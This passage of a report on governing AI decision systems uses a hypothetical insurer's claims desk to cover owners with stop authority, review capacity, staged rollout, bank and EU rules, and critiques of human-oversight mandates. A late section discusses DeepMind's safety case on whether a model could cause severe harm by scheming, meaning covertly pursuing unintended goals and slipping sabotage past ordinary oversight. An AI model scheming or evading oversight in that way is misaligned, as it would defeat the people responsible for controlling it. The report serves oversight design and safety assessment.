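| System owner with the power to stop | Staff see a fault but wait for someone else to act |
| Deputy | Nobody can stop the system while the owner is on holiday |
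| Written decision rights | Reviewers ask permission to correct obvious mistakes, or leave them alone |
| Budget of review hours | Volume grows and each review gets shorter |
| Decision logs | Nobody can tell what caused an error or whom else it affected |
| Route for appeals | Customers reach only people who can't change the decision |
| Incident reporting with deadlines | Managers and customers hear about a failure months later |

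The system owner is the named person who is accountable for an AI system in production and has the authority to stop it. At the insurer, the head of claims is a better choice than the engineer, who understands the system but can't hire reviewers or change what the department tells customers. The owner should be able to stop the system without asking anyone, cut the number of claims it handles, and refuse an update. Restarting it should require a second person's agreement, because a needless stop delays some claims for a few hours, while a hasty restart could repeat the fault thousands of times.

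The deputy needs the same powers and access as the owner, because an owner who takes 25 days of holiday a year is away for 150,000 of the system's decisions.

An owner has authority only over the firm's own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish between agents that one organisation controls, such as those in an internal claims pipeline, and agents that deal with other organisations' agents. If repair companies start sending invoices through their own agents, the insurer can refuse the messages but can't switch off the agents.

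Written decision rights let people act without asking permission. The insurer might let any reviewer overturn a refusal and any team leader pause one kind of claim, while only the owner or deputy can stop the whole system. Team leaders will probably use their power more often than the owner. Pausing slow-leak refusals might add only a few dozen cases a day, but stopping the whole system sends people thousands of claims, more than they can handle, so an owner will hesitate to do it.

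The AI system also needs limits on its authority. Kasneci and Kasneci want separate software to enforce them, partly to guard against prompt injection. They would automate low-risk actions, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones. An insurer that wants a person to approve every payment above $5,000 should therefore build that limit into its payment software as well as into the model's instructions.

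A budget of review hours prevents anyone from adding work without adding time. The original two reviewers have 12 hours a day between them. At 80% utilisation, the insurer can commit 9.6 of those hours, enough for 115 five-minute checks. Managers must find more reviewers if they want more cases checked, and must put any decision to reduce the number of checks per case in writing.

The insurer should also budget for appeals. Suppose the system refuses a fifth of its 6,000 daily claims and 5% of those customers appeal. At 20 minutes each, the 60 appeals take 20 hours a day, and the insurer needs five reviewers to keep utilisation below 80%. These reviewers should not be the people who confirmed the refusal, and they need the full file and the authority to reverse the decision. They should also report successful appeals to the system owner, who can check other claims for the same mistake.

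Decision logs make that search possible. If the log holds the model version and the reason for each refusal, the owner can list every slow-leak refusal since the vendor's update, including those that customers never appealed. Kasneci and Kasneci would also record the evidence the system used, any signs of uncertainty, and the rule that authorised the action. The insurer can test its log by asking someone who wasn't involved to explain ten refusals from six months ago.

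Incident reports need deadlines because the people affected may otherwise wait months to hear, as happened with the Medicare breach in Australia. The clock should start when an employee first suspects a fault, not when investigators confirm one, because a slow investigation would then delay the report. At the insurer, staff might have an hour to tell the owner, the owner a day to tell the risk department, and the firm two weeks to write to customers, or less if the law requires it.

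### How banks separate owners from checkers

The head of claims has a conflict of interest, because her department's costs fall when the system handles more claims with fewer reviewers. Banks have a similar problem with traders and lenders, and many divide responsibility for risk among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. Under international standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), business units manage the operational risks they take, an independent risk department oversees them, and internal audit checks the work of both.

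The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, expects large banks to put these roles in a formal written framework (OCC, 2025). In December 2025, it proposed raising the size threshold for these standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion.

At the insurer, the claims department would run the system and its reviews. Risk staff who don't report to the head of claims would test the system before launch, choose the planted errors, and have the power to restrict its use. If the claims department chose the planted errors, it could pick easy ones to make its reviewers look good. Auditors would check that both groups were doing their jobs, perhaps by picking ten approvals and looking for the evidence behind each.

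The arrangement is harder to run than to design. According to the Risk.net article *The three lines of defence*, it has caused banks "no end of difficulty", although its supporters say traders and salespeople have become less likely to dismiss questions about risk. At the insurer, the claims department might rely on the risk staff to catch errors, even though they see only a sample, while the risk staff assume the reviewers will catch them. A small firm may also have too few people for three separate groups. It could ask the head of motor claims to check the home claims system, as long as she has the time, the knowledge and the standing to get it changed.

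### Model validation, from SR 11-7 to the current guidance

Banks use statistical models to price loans and detect fraud, and they call testing these models validation. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on validation, known as SR 11-7. Another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. Under the FDIC's text (2024), each model has an owner who is ultimately accountable for its use and performance. The people who validate the model should generally not have built it or have a stake in the result. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints.

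Validators check whether the design makes sense, monitor whether the model still works as conditions change, and compare its outputs with what actually happened. At the claims desk, the comparison with outcomes would matter most, because nobody can tell from a language model's design how it will treat a burst pipe. Monitoring would include tracking overrides, cases where a reviewer reverses the system's decision. According to the regulators, a high override rate often means that a model needs revision. If reviewers overturn 8% of slow-leak refusals but only 1% of other decisions, the insurer should fix how the system handles slow leaks, because the reviewers are probably missing some of the mistakes.

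On 17 April 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version still describes inventories, clear roles, independent challenge and, in general, validation before first use. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but banks can now decide how often to validate. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

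More importantly for a claims desk, the new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, because the regulators considered them novel and rapidly evolving. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators would ask for information about how banks use these systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, objects that bankers must meanwhile sort out many of the problems themselves. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank's use of a list like the one in Cigna's PxDx would probably not count as a model, however many people it affected.

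In November 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order (OCC, 2026). Under the framework, a bank may classify a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

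*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists practices that banks may adopt, including a complete inventory, an accountable owner for each use, approval at several points in a system's life, and tests of whether the bank can suspend a system and recover. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that routine examinations now include detailed questions on AI governance, vendors and kill switches.

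The most useful feature of bank guidance for an insurer is that someone other than the head of claims can restrict the claims system. An insurer does not have to follow the guidance, and copying it would not make the system safe.

### Central committee or local approval?

The insurer must also decide who approves new systems and changes to existing ones. Its monthly committee has time for 48 hearings a year. New systems would need 54 hearings, and changes to 24 existing systems would need another 48, for a total of 102. The committee could hold fewer than half of them.

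If each department approved its own systems, the queue would disappear, but the head of claims would be judging a project she wants to launch. The 2011 bank guidance warns that people are less likely to challenge a model's results when those results benefit them. A claims department would quickly investigate a system that overpaid customers, but it might be slower to notice wrongful refusals because they make its costs look better.

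Departments would also apply different standards. The home insurance team might run a month of tests while the motor team tests the model on only a few claims before launching, so two customers of the same insurer would get different protection. No department would see the risks it shares with the others. If five departments rely on the same vendor's model, one bad update could disrupt all of them at once, even though each had judged its own exposure small.

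A mixed arrangement avoids most of these problems. Central risk staff write the rules, departments approve low-risk uses under those rules, and the committee hears the rest. If three quarters of the hearings concern low-risk uses, the committee's load falls from 102 hearings a year to about 26, which take up 53% of its time. The 2011 bank guidance had some of the same features. Each business line could keep its own model inventory, but a specific party also had to maintain one for the whole bank. Risk staff could let a bank use a model before full validation, subject to limits on its use and a timeline for finishing the validation.

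Under the mixed arrangement, a department can avoid the committee by calling its system low-risk. The insurer can make this harder by asking questions that leave little room for opinion. A proposal would go to the committee if the system can refuse or pay money, if it can act before a person has looked, or if staff can't undo what it does. Risk staff should also recheck a random sample of local approvals, and a department that often gets the answers wrong should lose the right to approve its own systems.

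A firm with two or three AI systems probably doesn't need any of this, because a committee can hear every proposal within a month or two.

### Expanding the claims desk in stages

Approval for the system to decide 60 claims a day should not cover 6,000. The OCC's framework lists operating volume among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved. The insurer could expand the system's use in four stages, under conditions it writes down before it starts. It receives 6,000 claims a day throughout, and its existing staff decide the ones the system doesn't.

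| Stage | What people check | Reviewers | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 a day, no effect | Staff decide every claim without seeing the system's answer | Existing staff | The error rate is below 2% | The error rate is too high: fix the system and start again |
| 60 a day | Every decision | 2, at 42% utilisation | Reviewers catch at least half of planted errors, and a rehearsed shutdown works | The error rate passes 2%, or staff cannot undo a harmful mistake |
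| 600 a day | 110 checks and 20 random low-tier claims | 3, at 60% | The low-tier error rate is below 1.5%, planned utilisation is below 80%, and staff stop a simulated fault within 24 minutes | The low-tier error rate passes 1.5%, or utilisation stays above 90% for a week |
| 6,000 a day | 1,100 checks and 40 random low-tier claims | 20, at 79% | Final stage | As at 600 a day, or staff miss the 24-minute limit in a rehearsal |

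In the stage where the system's decisions have no effect, the insurer compares them with those of its staff. After 20 working days it has 1,200 comparisons. If the system got 12 wrong, its true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.7%, which meets the 2% limit. A much shorter trial would hold back good systems, because with 300 comparisons the insurer would have only about a one in five chance of showing that a system with a 1% error rate meets the limit.

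When the system and an employee disagree, either could be wrong, so somebody has to judge each disagreement from the full file. They also have to review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may have made the same mistake. From these reviews, the insurer also learns how often its own staff are wrong, which it may never have measured. But because staff don't see the system's answers at this stage, the trial can't show whether they would start to accept those answers too easily.

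The insurer tests this at 60 live decisions a day by planting errors among the cases reviewers check. The stage should last longer than customers usually take to appeal. If most appeals arrive within six weeks, a two-week stage would end before the insurer had heard from most of the people it had wrongly refused.

At 600 claims a day, the insurer stops checking every claim and introduces its risk tiers. The 110 daily checks would take 76% of two reviewers' time. Adding 20 randomly chosen low-tier claims a day would raise that to 90%, so the insurer needs a third reviewer. After 60 working days, it would have results for 1,200 low-tier claims, enough to judge a tier that nobody otherwise checks.

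At 6,000 claims a day, 16 reviewers could do the 1,100 checks, but the work would take 95% of their available time, so they couldn't finish if one of them were off sick. With 20 reviewers, the insurer can also check 40 random claims a day. If three reviewers were away, the other 17 would still have 102 hours for 95 hours of work.

Higher volume also leaves less time to react. If an update makes a tenth of the system's decisions wrong, the system will make 30 mistakes in five working days at 60 decisions a day, in half a day at 600, and in 24 minutes at 6,000. A daily sample of 40 claims is far too slow to catch this, so the final stage needs automatic alarms, for example on the number of slow-leak refusals per hour, and people who have practised responding to them. A rehearsal should begin with a simulated alarm on a day when the owner is away, and end when the system has stopped making decisions.

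The insurer expands when planned utilisation is below 80% but moves the desk back a stage only if utilisation stays above 90% for a week. It left this gap so that one busy day doesn't reverse an expansion.

The insurer can go back only if somebody can decide the claims. If it keeps only its 20 reviewers after the final stage, they could decide at most 1,440 claims a day at five minutes each. Stopping the system would then add 4,560 claims to the backlog every day, so the owner would be under heavy pressure to leave a faulty system running. The insurer can reduce this problem by keeping some of its old claims staff until the final stage has run for several months, and by keeping the previous version of the model ready to take over.

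### When the system changes

An approval should apply to a particular version of the system, with particular data, permissions and volume. The owner can approve small changes, such as correcting the spelling in a letter, and record them in the log. A new model, data source or permission needs fresh approval.

The insurer can test a new version by running it beside the old one on the same claims, with only the old one's decisions taking effect. The 2011 bank guidance recommended comparing both versions with actual outcomes, and advised that an adjusted model that did no better than the original was probably not ready to replace it. High volume helps here. If the two versions disagree on 2% of a day's claims, reviewers have 120 cases to judge, which takes ten of the roughly 25 hours that the 20 reviewers together have to spare each day. An update that caused burst pipes to be treated as slow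 leaks would probably produce a cluster of disagreements on the first day, before it had affected any customer. The comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so reviewers still have to check random samples.

For this to work, the insurer needs to control when a new version arrives. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of updates and keep the old version available for a while. If the vendor refuses, the insurer can test the system each morning before it decides any new claims, using a fixed set of old claims with known answers, including several for burst pipes.

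New permissions may require a bigger step back. If the system gains the power to issue payments, it can make mistakes that no earlier stage tested for. The insurer could let it keep deciding 6,000 claims a day but issue only 60 payments a day at first.

Software can enforce some of these rules. Some of the tools that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed check an update against legal and safety requirements, written as computer-readable rules, before it goes live. Such a rule can confirm that the system passed a test, but not that the test cases were good. Nirujan and colleagues also found that existing tools rarely connect warnings from a running system to the people accountable for it. An alarm about slow-leak refusals should therefore go directly to the owner and the deputy, who can stop the system.

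### When the structure becomes paperwork

A sceptic could still expect all of this to turn into paperwork. Many companies in EY's survey had a governance policy but still bypassed the process to meet a deadline. Bank regulators have also become wary of rewarding paperwork. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation.

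The clearest warning sign is a review that never changes an outcome. In 2011 the bank regulators suggested that validators could show their influence by pointing to cases where their work led a bank to change a model or how it used one. Suppose the insurer's committee has approved 40 proposals in a row without asking for any changes. If one proposal in ten needed a change and the committee always noticed, the chance of such a run would be only about 1.5%.

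A possible innocent explanation is that departments learned the criteria and fixed the problems before applying. The insurer can check this by comparing early drafts with the final proposals. It can also submit a deliberately flawed proposal, such as one that tests the system on claims the developers had used to adjust it, and see whether the committee notices.

Records can reveal other problems. An approval dated after the launch can't have influenced it, and an owner who has left the firm is no longer able to stop the system. A year without incident reports is suspicious if the system makes 60 mistakes a day. An inventory that lists every system as low-risk is also suspicious, especially if the departments did the rating.

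Some parts of the structure are worth keeping even if they rarely change anything. A deputy may never have to stop the system, and nobody may ever look up most of the decisions in the log. The insurer can test these parts with rehearsals. It can drop any other form if nobody can name a decision the form changed in the past year and no law requires it. A tool that only drafts meeting notes might need only a line in the inventory and a named owner.

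## What do standards and laws require, and does formal governance work?

An insurer might appoint system owners and plant errors because it expects these measures to help, or because a regulator, customer or auditor wants to see them. Two voluntary frameworks apply to AI in general, and Singapore has published a third for agents. The European Union and California have passed laws, but the EU's rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

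### Two voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework as guidance in 2023 and does not certify anyone against it. As Naito notes, organisations following it should define and document how people will oversee their AI systems. They should also keep an inventory of systems and decide who is responsible for switching one off. Organisations decide for themselves how many reviewers they need.

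ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also published in 2023, is voluntary too, but an organisation can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. Customers can then require the certificate as a condition of a contract. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it sets policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and checks its own work. Auditors look for records of all this, including internal audits and reviews by senior managers. The organisation must also explain why it left out any of the controls in the standard's annex.

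The insurer could get a certificate with two reviewers for 6,000 daily claims if it concluded in its risk assessment that two were enough and the auditor accepted the reasoning. A good auditor would question that conclusion, but the standard contains no figure to check it against.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Providers, which develop such systems, have different duties from deployers, which use them.

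The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. A firm that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one such standard, on quality management for providers.

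A system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private lender therefore has some reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements.

The hypothetical insurer may not be covered, because Annex III mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover. A system that decides home insurance claims is therefore probably not high-risk.

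The European Commission's text of *Article 14* is mainly about how providers design a system. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

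The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following their sector's rules on internal governance.

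Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but under the 2026 amendments they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

### California's rule for medical decisions

California's SB 1120 covers health insurers that use software to help decide whether care is medically necessary. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed and competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

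The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer that uses a simple list of codes, as Cigna did, would gain little by arguing that its software isn't AI.

A refusal sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Insurers must give patients the reasons in writing and tell them how to complain. They must also review the software's performance periodically and let regulators inspect it. Regulators can impose a penalty for each failure to comply. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

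SB 1120 also usually gives an insurer five business days to decide on a request for care once it has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. Suppose software flags 600 requests a day for possible refusal, and a proper review takes ten minutes. The insurer would need 17 clinicians working six hours a day, and if it employed only five, they would have three minutes for each request.

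The law also forbids the insurer from refusing care without a review, but it does not stop software from approving care. An insurer that won't hire more clinicians can approve more requests automatically, which favours patients, or shorten its reviews. With three-minute reviews, every decision could still be on time and carry a clinician's name, so a regulator would have to judge whether three minutes was long enough to consider the patient's history.

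### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the first version (January 2026) as a best-practice guide. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

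IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It recommends that people approve only certain actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and anything unusual for that agent. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and for high-risk actions the reviewer may have to write a justification. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it. At the claims desk, this should mean holding a payment until a person is available, because refusing the claim would penalise the customer for a staffing problem.

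One of IMDA's examples is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. It can read files without approval, but by default it must ask before editing them or running commands. It explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. If a command resembles one the user has already approved but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask again. These features address some known weaknesses of approval prompts, but IMDA does not report how many bad commands users catch with them.

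### Review capacity, authority to stop and records

| Framework | Binding? | Review capacity | Authority to stop | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | No | Organisation defines its own oversight | Organisation assigns responsibility for switching off | Documented roles, risks and processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only through a contract | Organisation decides what staff it needs | Depends on the controls it adopts | Policies, risk assessments and audit results |
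| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent, trained people with "necessary support" | Overseers can stop the system, and deployers must suspend a risky one | Logs for at least six months |
| SB 1120 | Yes, since January 2025 | A clinician considers every refusal | Clinicians decide refusals, but there is no rule on switching software off | Reasons for refusals and a named clinician |
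| Singapore | No | People approve selected actions, and audits check the reviewers | System blocks actions nobody can approve | Logs of agents' actions and decisions |

The frameworks are more specific about keeping records and stopping AI systems than about how much time reviewers should have. This is partly justified, because five minutes may be more than enough to review a vitamin D test but far too little for cancer treatment. A rule could still require each firm to state how much review time it allows and show that this is enough.

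Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse when they have less time. Naito argues that Article 14 presupposes that reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve, and cites research on patent examiners, who get less time per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. These examiners are experienced professionals with clear authority to refuse, so competence and authority don't compensate for having less time.

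### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green (2022), a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can defend a bad system by saying that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

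Workload is part of the problem. Green points out that the people who oversee algorithms such as Gmail's have many cases to review and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

The evidence for the first flaw is strong for some tasks and weaker for others. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but radiologists in a working clinic caught 70% of planted cancers. A mandate that puts trained people in good conditions may prevent a lot of harm even though they miss some errors. Green's argument is most convincing where a policy requires a person without considering what that person can realistically do.

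Legitimation is harder to prove, because that would require evidence that organisations adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, or keep faulty ones longer, because a person is nominally in charge. Cigna's defence in court is consistent with his argument, since the company relied on its doctors' signatures to show that it had kept its promise to patients. But Cigna also had a financial reason to use its system, regardless of the signatures.

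Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to support any proposed oversight with empirical evidence. The public or its representatives would have to approve these justifications before the agency could adopt the system. A private insurer has no electorate, but a regulator or its own independent risk staff could play a similar role.

### Can a law require proof that oversight works?

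A defender of oversight mandates could reply that the problem is bad drafting, and that if people often fail as overseers, the law can require an organisation to prove that its own overseers succeed. Green's proposal already includes such a requirement, so he and the defender would disagree mainly about how well existing rules demand that proof.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives regulators a basis for challenging weak oversight. But the article lists what overseers must be able to do, and a provider might satisfy much of the list with a stop button, clear instructions and a warning about automation bias. The article does not require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs overseers catch. A warning is also a weak safeguard, since even training did not help people notice problems the system had not flagged in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues.

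In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The vendor can warn reviewers at the claims desk about the bias, but only the insurer can give them more than 7.2 seconds per case.

Article 26 partly fills this gap, because "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. But it also preserves deployers' freedom to organise their own resources, so a firm could argue that staffing is its own decision. The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply both articles, and it could use those guidelines to ask firms for detection rates.

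SB 1120 is clearer about what the reviewer must do. A clinician who signs a refusal without considering the patient's history has broken the law, even if every form is complete. But the regular performance reviews it requires cover the software, not the clinician. Insurers must also check their own compliance, partly by reviewing complaints and trends, but complaints are a poor guide if few patients appeal.

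IMDA's guidance comes closest to the defender's reply because it recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Its suggested measures include how often reviewers override the agent, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions are unusual. These are easy to collect, but unlike planted errors, they don't distinguish careless reviewers from a good system. The guidance is also voluntary.

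A law could require high-volume users of AI to plant errors among real cases before launch and every six months afterwards, report what share their reviewers catch, and show that the reviewers have enough hours to maintain that rate at the planned volume. An independent body should choose the errors. Such a law would cost firms money and might be excessive for small ones, but it would test oversight much more directly than any of the five frameworks does.

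### Assurance of a product and of the organisation using it

Product assurance is evidence that a system behaves as claimed under stated conditions, while organisational assurance is evidence that the people running it have the staff, authority and procedures to use it safely. A vendor might show that its model decides 99% of test claims correctly, but that doesn't show that the insurer has enough people to catch the errors. An insurer could also have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though its claims system performs badly.

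Article 14 mainly concerns the product, while Article 26 concerns the organisation using it. The only harmonised standard published so far covers the provider's organisation, so providers still have no harmonised standard for designing systems that people can oversee.

The two kinds of assurance can depend on each other. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Causing such harm would require the model to match the most skilled people at stealth and know enough about its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

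*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit case, but found that the model tests alone could not support its conclusion.

DeepMind's argument also relied on the claim that ordinary oversight prevents nearly all Google employees from causing severe harm. It reasoned that a model under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found only a short appeal to past experience supporting the claim about employees, with no worked examples or threat modelling.

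The reviewers offered two counterexamples from elsewhere. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls let a harmful change through without any stealth involved. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike update exceeds it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone.

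The examples weaken the general claim that oversight prevents severe harm, although they don't show that Google's controls would fail. DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, while its safety case was about deliberate sabotage, but sabotage that looks like an ordinary mistake might pass the same controls.

The reviewers also could not tell which Google teams would use the model, for what, or who would oversee them. Google has about 185,000 employees, so "internal deployment" could mean use by a few researchers or by much of the company. The reviewers could not tell whether the assessed system was the language model alone or included tools and memory. How widely the model is used and what the system includes would both affect how much damage a mistake could do.

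These gaps may exist only in the published document, since the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, which may have better internal evidence. They also did not know whether anyone had used the safety case to approve the model or whether it was only research. They recommend that developers give outside reviewers a description of the system, its users and its oversight, and state how long the safety case remains valid. Their review took about four person-months. An insurer could spend that much time on its claims system but not on every tool its staff want to try.

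### Do good engineering practices protect firms?

If formal governance works, better-organised firms should get better results from AI. Two large sources on software development disagree on this. According to Faros AI, the 2025 survey by Google's DORA research programme concluded that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that strong engineering foundations offer some protection. Faros AI's own records suggest that quality deteriorated just as much at firms with strong practices before they adopted AI as at other firms.

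Faros AI attributes the disagreement to method. Developers who answer surveys know they are writing code faster, but may not notice the resulting review queues and incidents until months later. This is plausible, because other people often have to deal with those problems. But records can also be ambiguous. Faros AI found that the ratio of deleted to added lines of code rose by 861% with heavy AI use, but says this could reflect wasted work, overdue replacement of old systems, or faster improvement of recent code.

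The two findings could both be true, because Faros AI measured percentage changes. Suppose a well-run firm has one incident per 1,000 code changes before adopting AI, and a badly run firm has ten. If the rate triples at both, Faros AI would find that good practices gave no protection. But the well-run firm would have two extra incidents per 1,000 changes and the badly run firm 20, so a survey could find that good practices helped. Publishing the incident rates for both kinds of firm, before and after adopting AI, would show whether this explains the disagreement.

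Even a clear answer would provide little evidence about the roles and approval stages an insurer might adopt. Strong engineering practice mostly means delivering software quickly and reliably, and a firm can do this very well without naming an owner for its AI systems or limiting its reviewers' workload.

### Does monitoring make AI more profitable?

EY's *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025) reports a survey of 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Those whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report revenue growth from it and 65% more likely to report cost savings.

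These are relative figures. Across all respondents, 54% reported revenue growth. If half the companies had real-time monitoring, a 34% relative difference would mean that about 62% of those with monitoring and 46% of those without reported growth. That is still a sizeable gap, but monitoring may not have caused it, since a company that already earns money from AI can afford better monitoring. EY, which sells advice on AI governance, describes the relationship as a correlation.

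In the same survey, EY also asked the executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. This casts doubt on the executives' other answers, because people who can't match a control to a risk may not be reliable judges of how well their company monitors AI.

Business results are also the wrong measure for many purposes. An insurer that wrongly refuses claims may save money, and a monitoring system that tracks only costs would record the savings as a success.

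### What a convincing study would compare

A good study would compare similar teams that use the same AI system on similar cases but are randomly assigned to different types of governance. An insurer with many claims teams, or several insurers working together, could form three groups. The first would continue with informal oversight. The second would get a policy, a named owner and the usual forms. The third would also get protected review hours, planted errors and an owner who has practised stopping the system. If the second group's governance made no difference but the third's did, firms would know which parts were worth paying for.

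The main outcome should be the share of all decisions that are wrong and reach a customer. Reviewers who don't know which group a case came from would judge a random sample from the full file. Researchers would also count delays, staff costs and correct decisions that reviewers overturned. They should publish actual rates as well as percentage changes, and continue the study for at least a year, because reviewers' attention and skills may decline slowly.

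Such a study would need about 4,700 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in uncaught errors from 1% in one group to 0.5% in another. At 20 minutes per decision, judging all three groups would take about 4,700 hours, or roughly eight weeks' work for the 20 reviewers in the insurer's final stage. The sample would have to be larger than this because decisions from the same team tend to resemble each other.

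California's law, SB 1120, allows a cheaper but weaker test. Researchers could ask independent doctors to judge random samples of refusals from before and after January 2025, in California and in states without such a law. If wrongful refusals fell more in California, SB 1120 might be the reason. But national insurers may have changed their systems everywhere, which would hide an effect, and other rules may have changed at the same time.

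A randomised study could also test Green's claim about legitimation. Researchers would show managers the same test results for a faulty system, tell half of them that a person will approve every decision, and count how many in each group put it into production.
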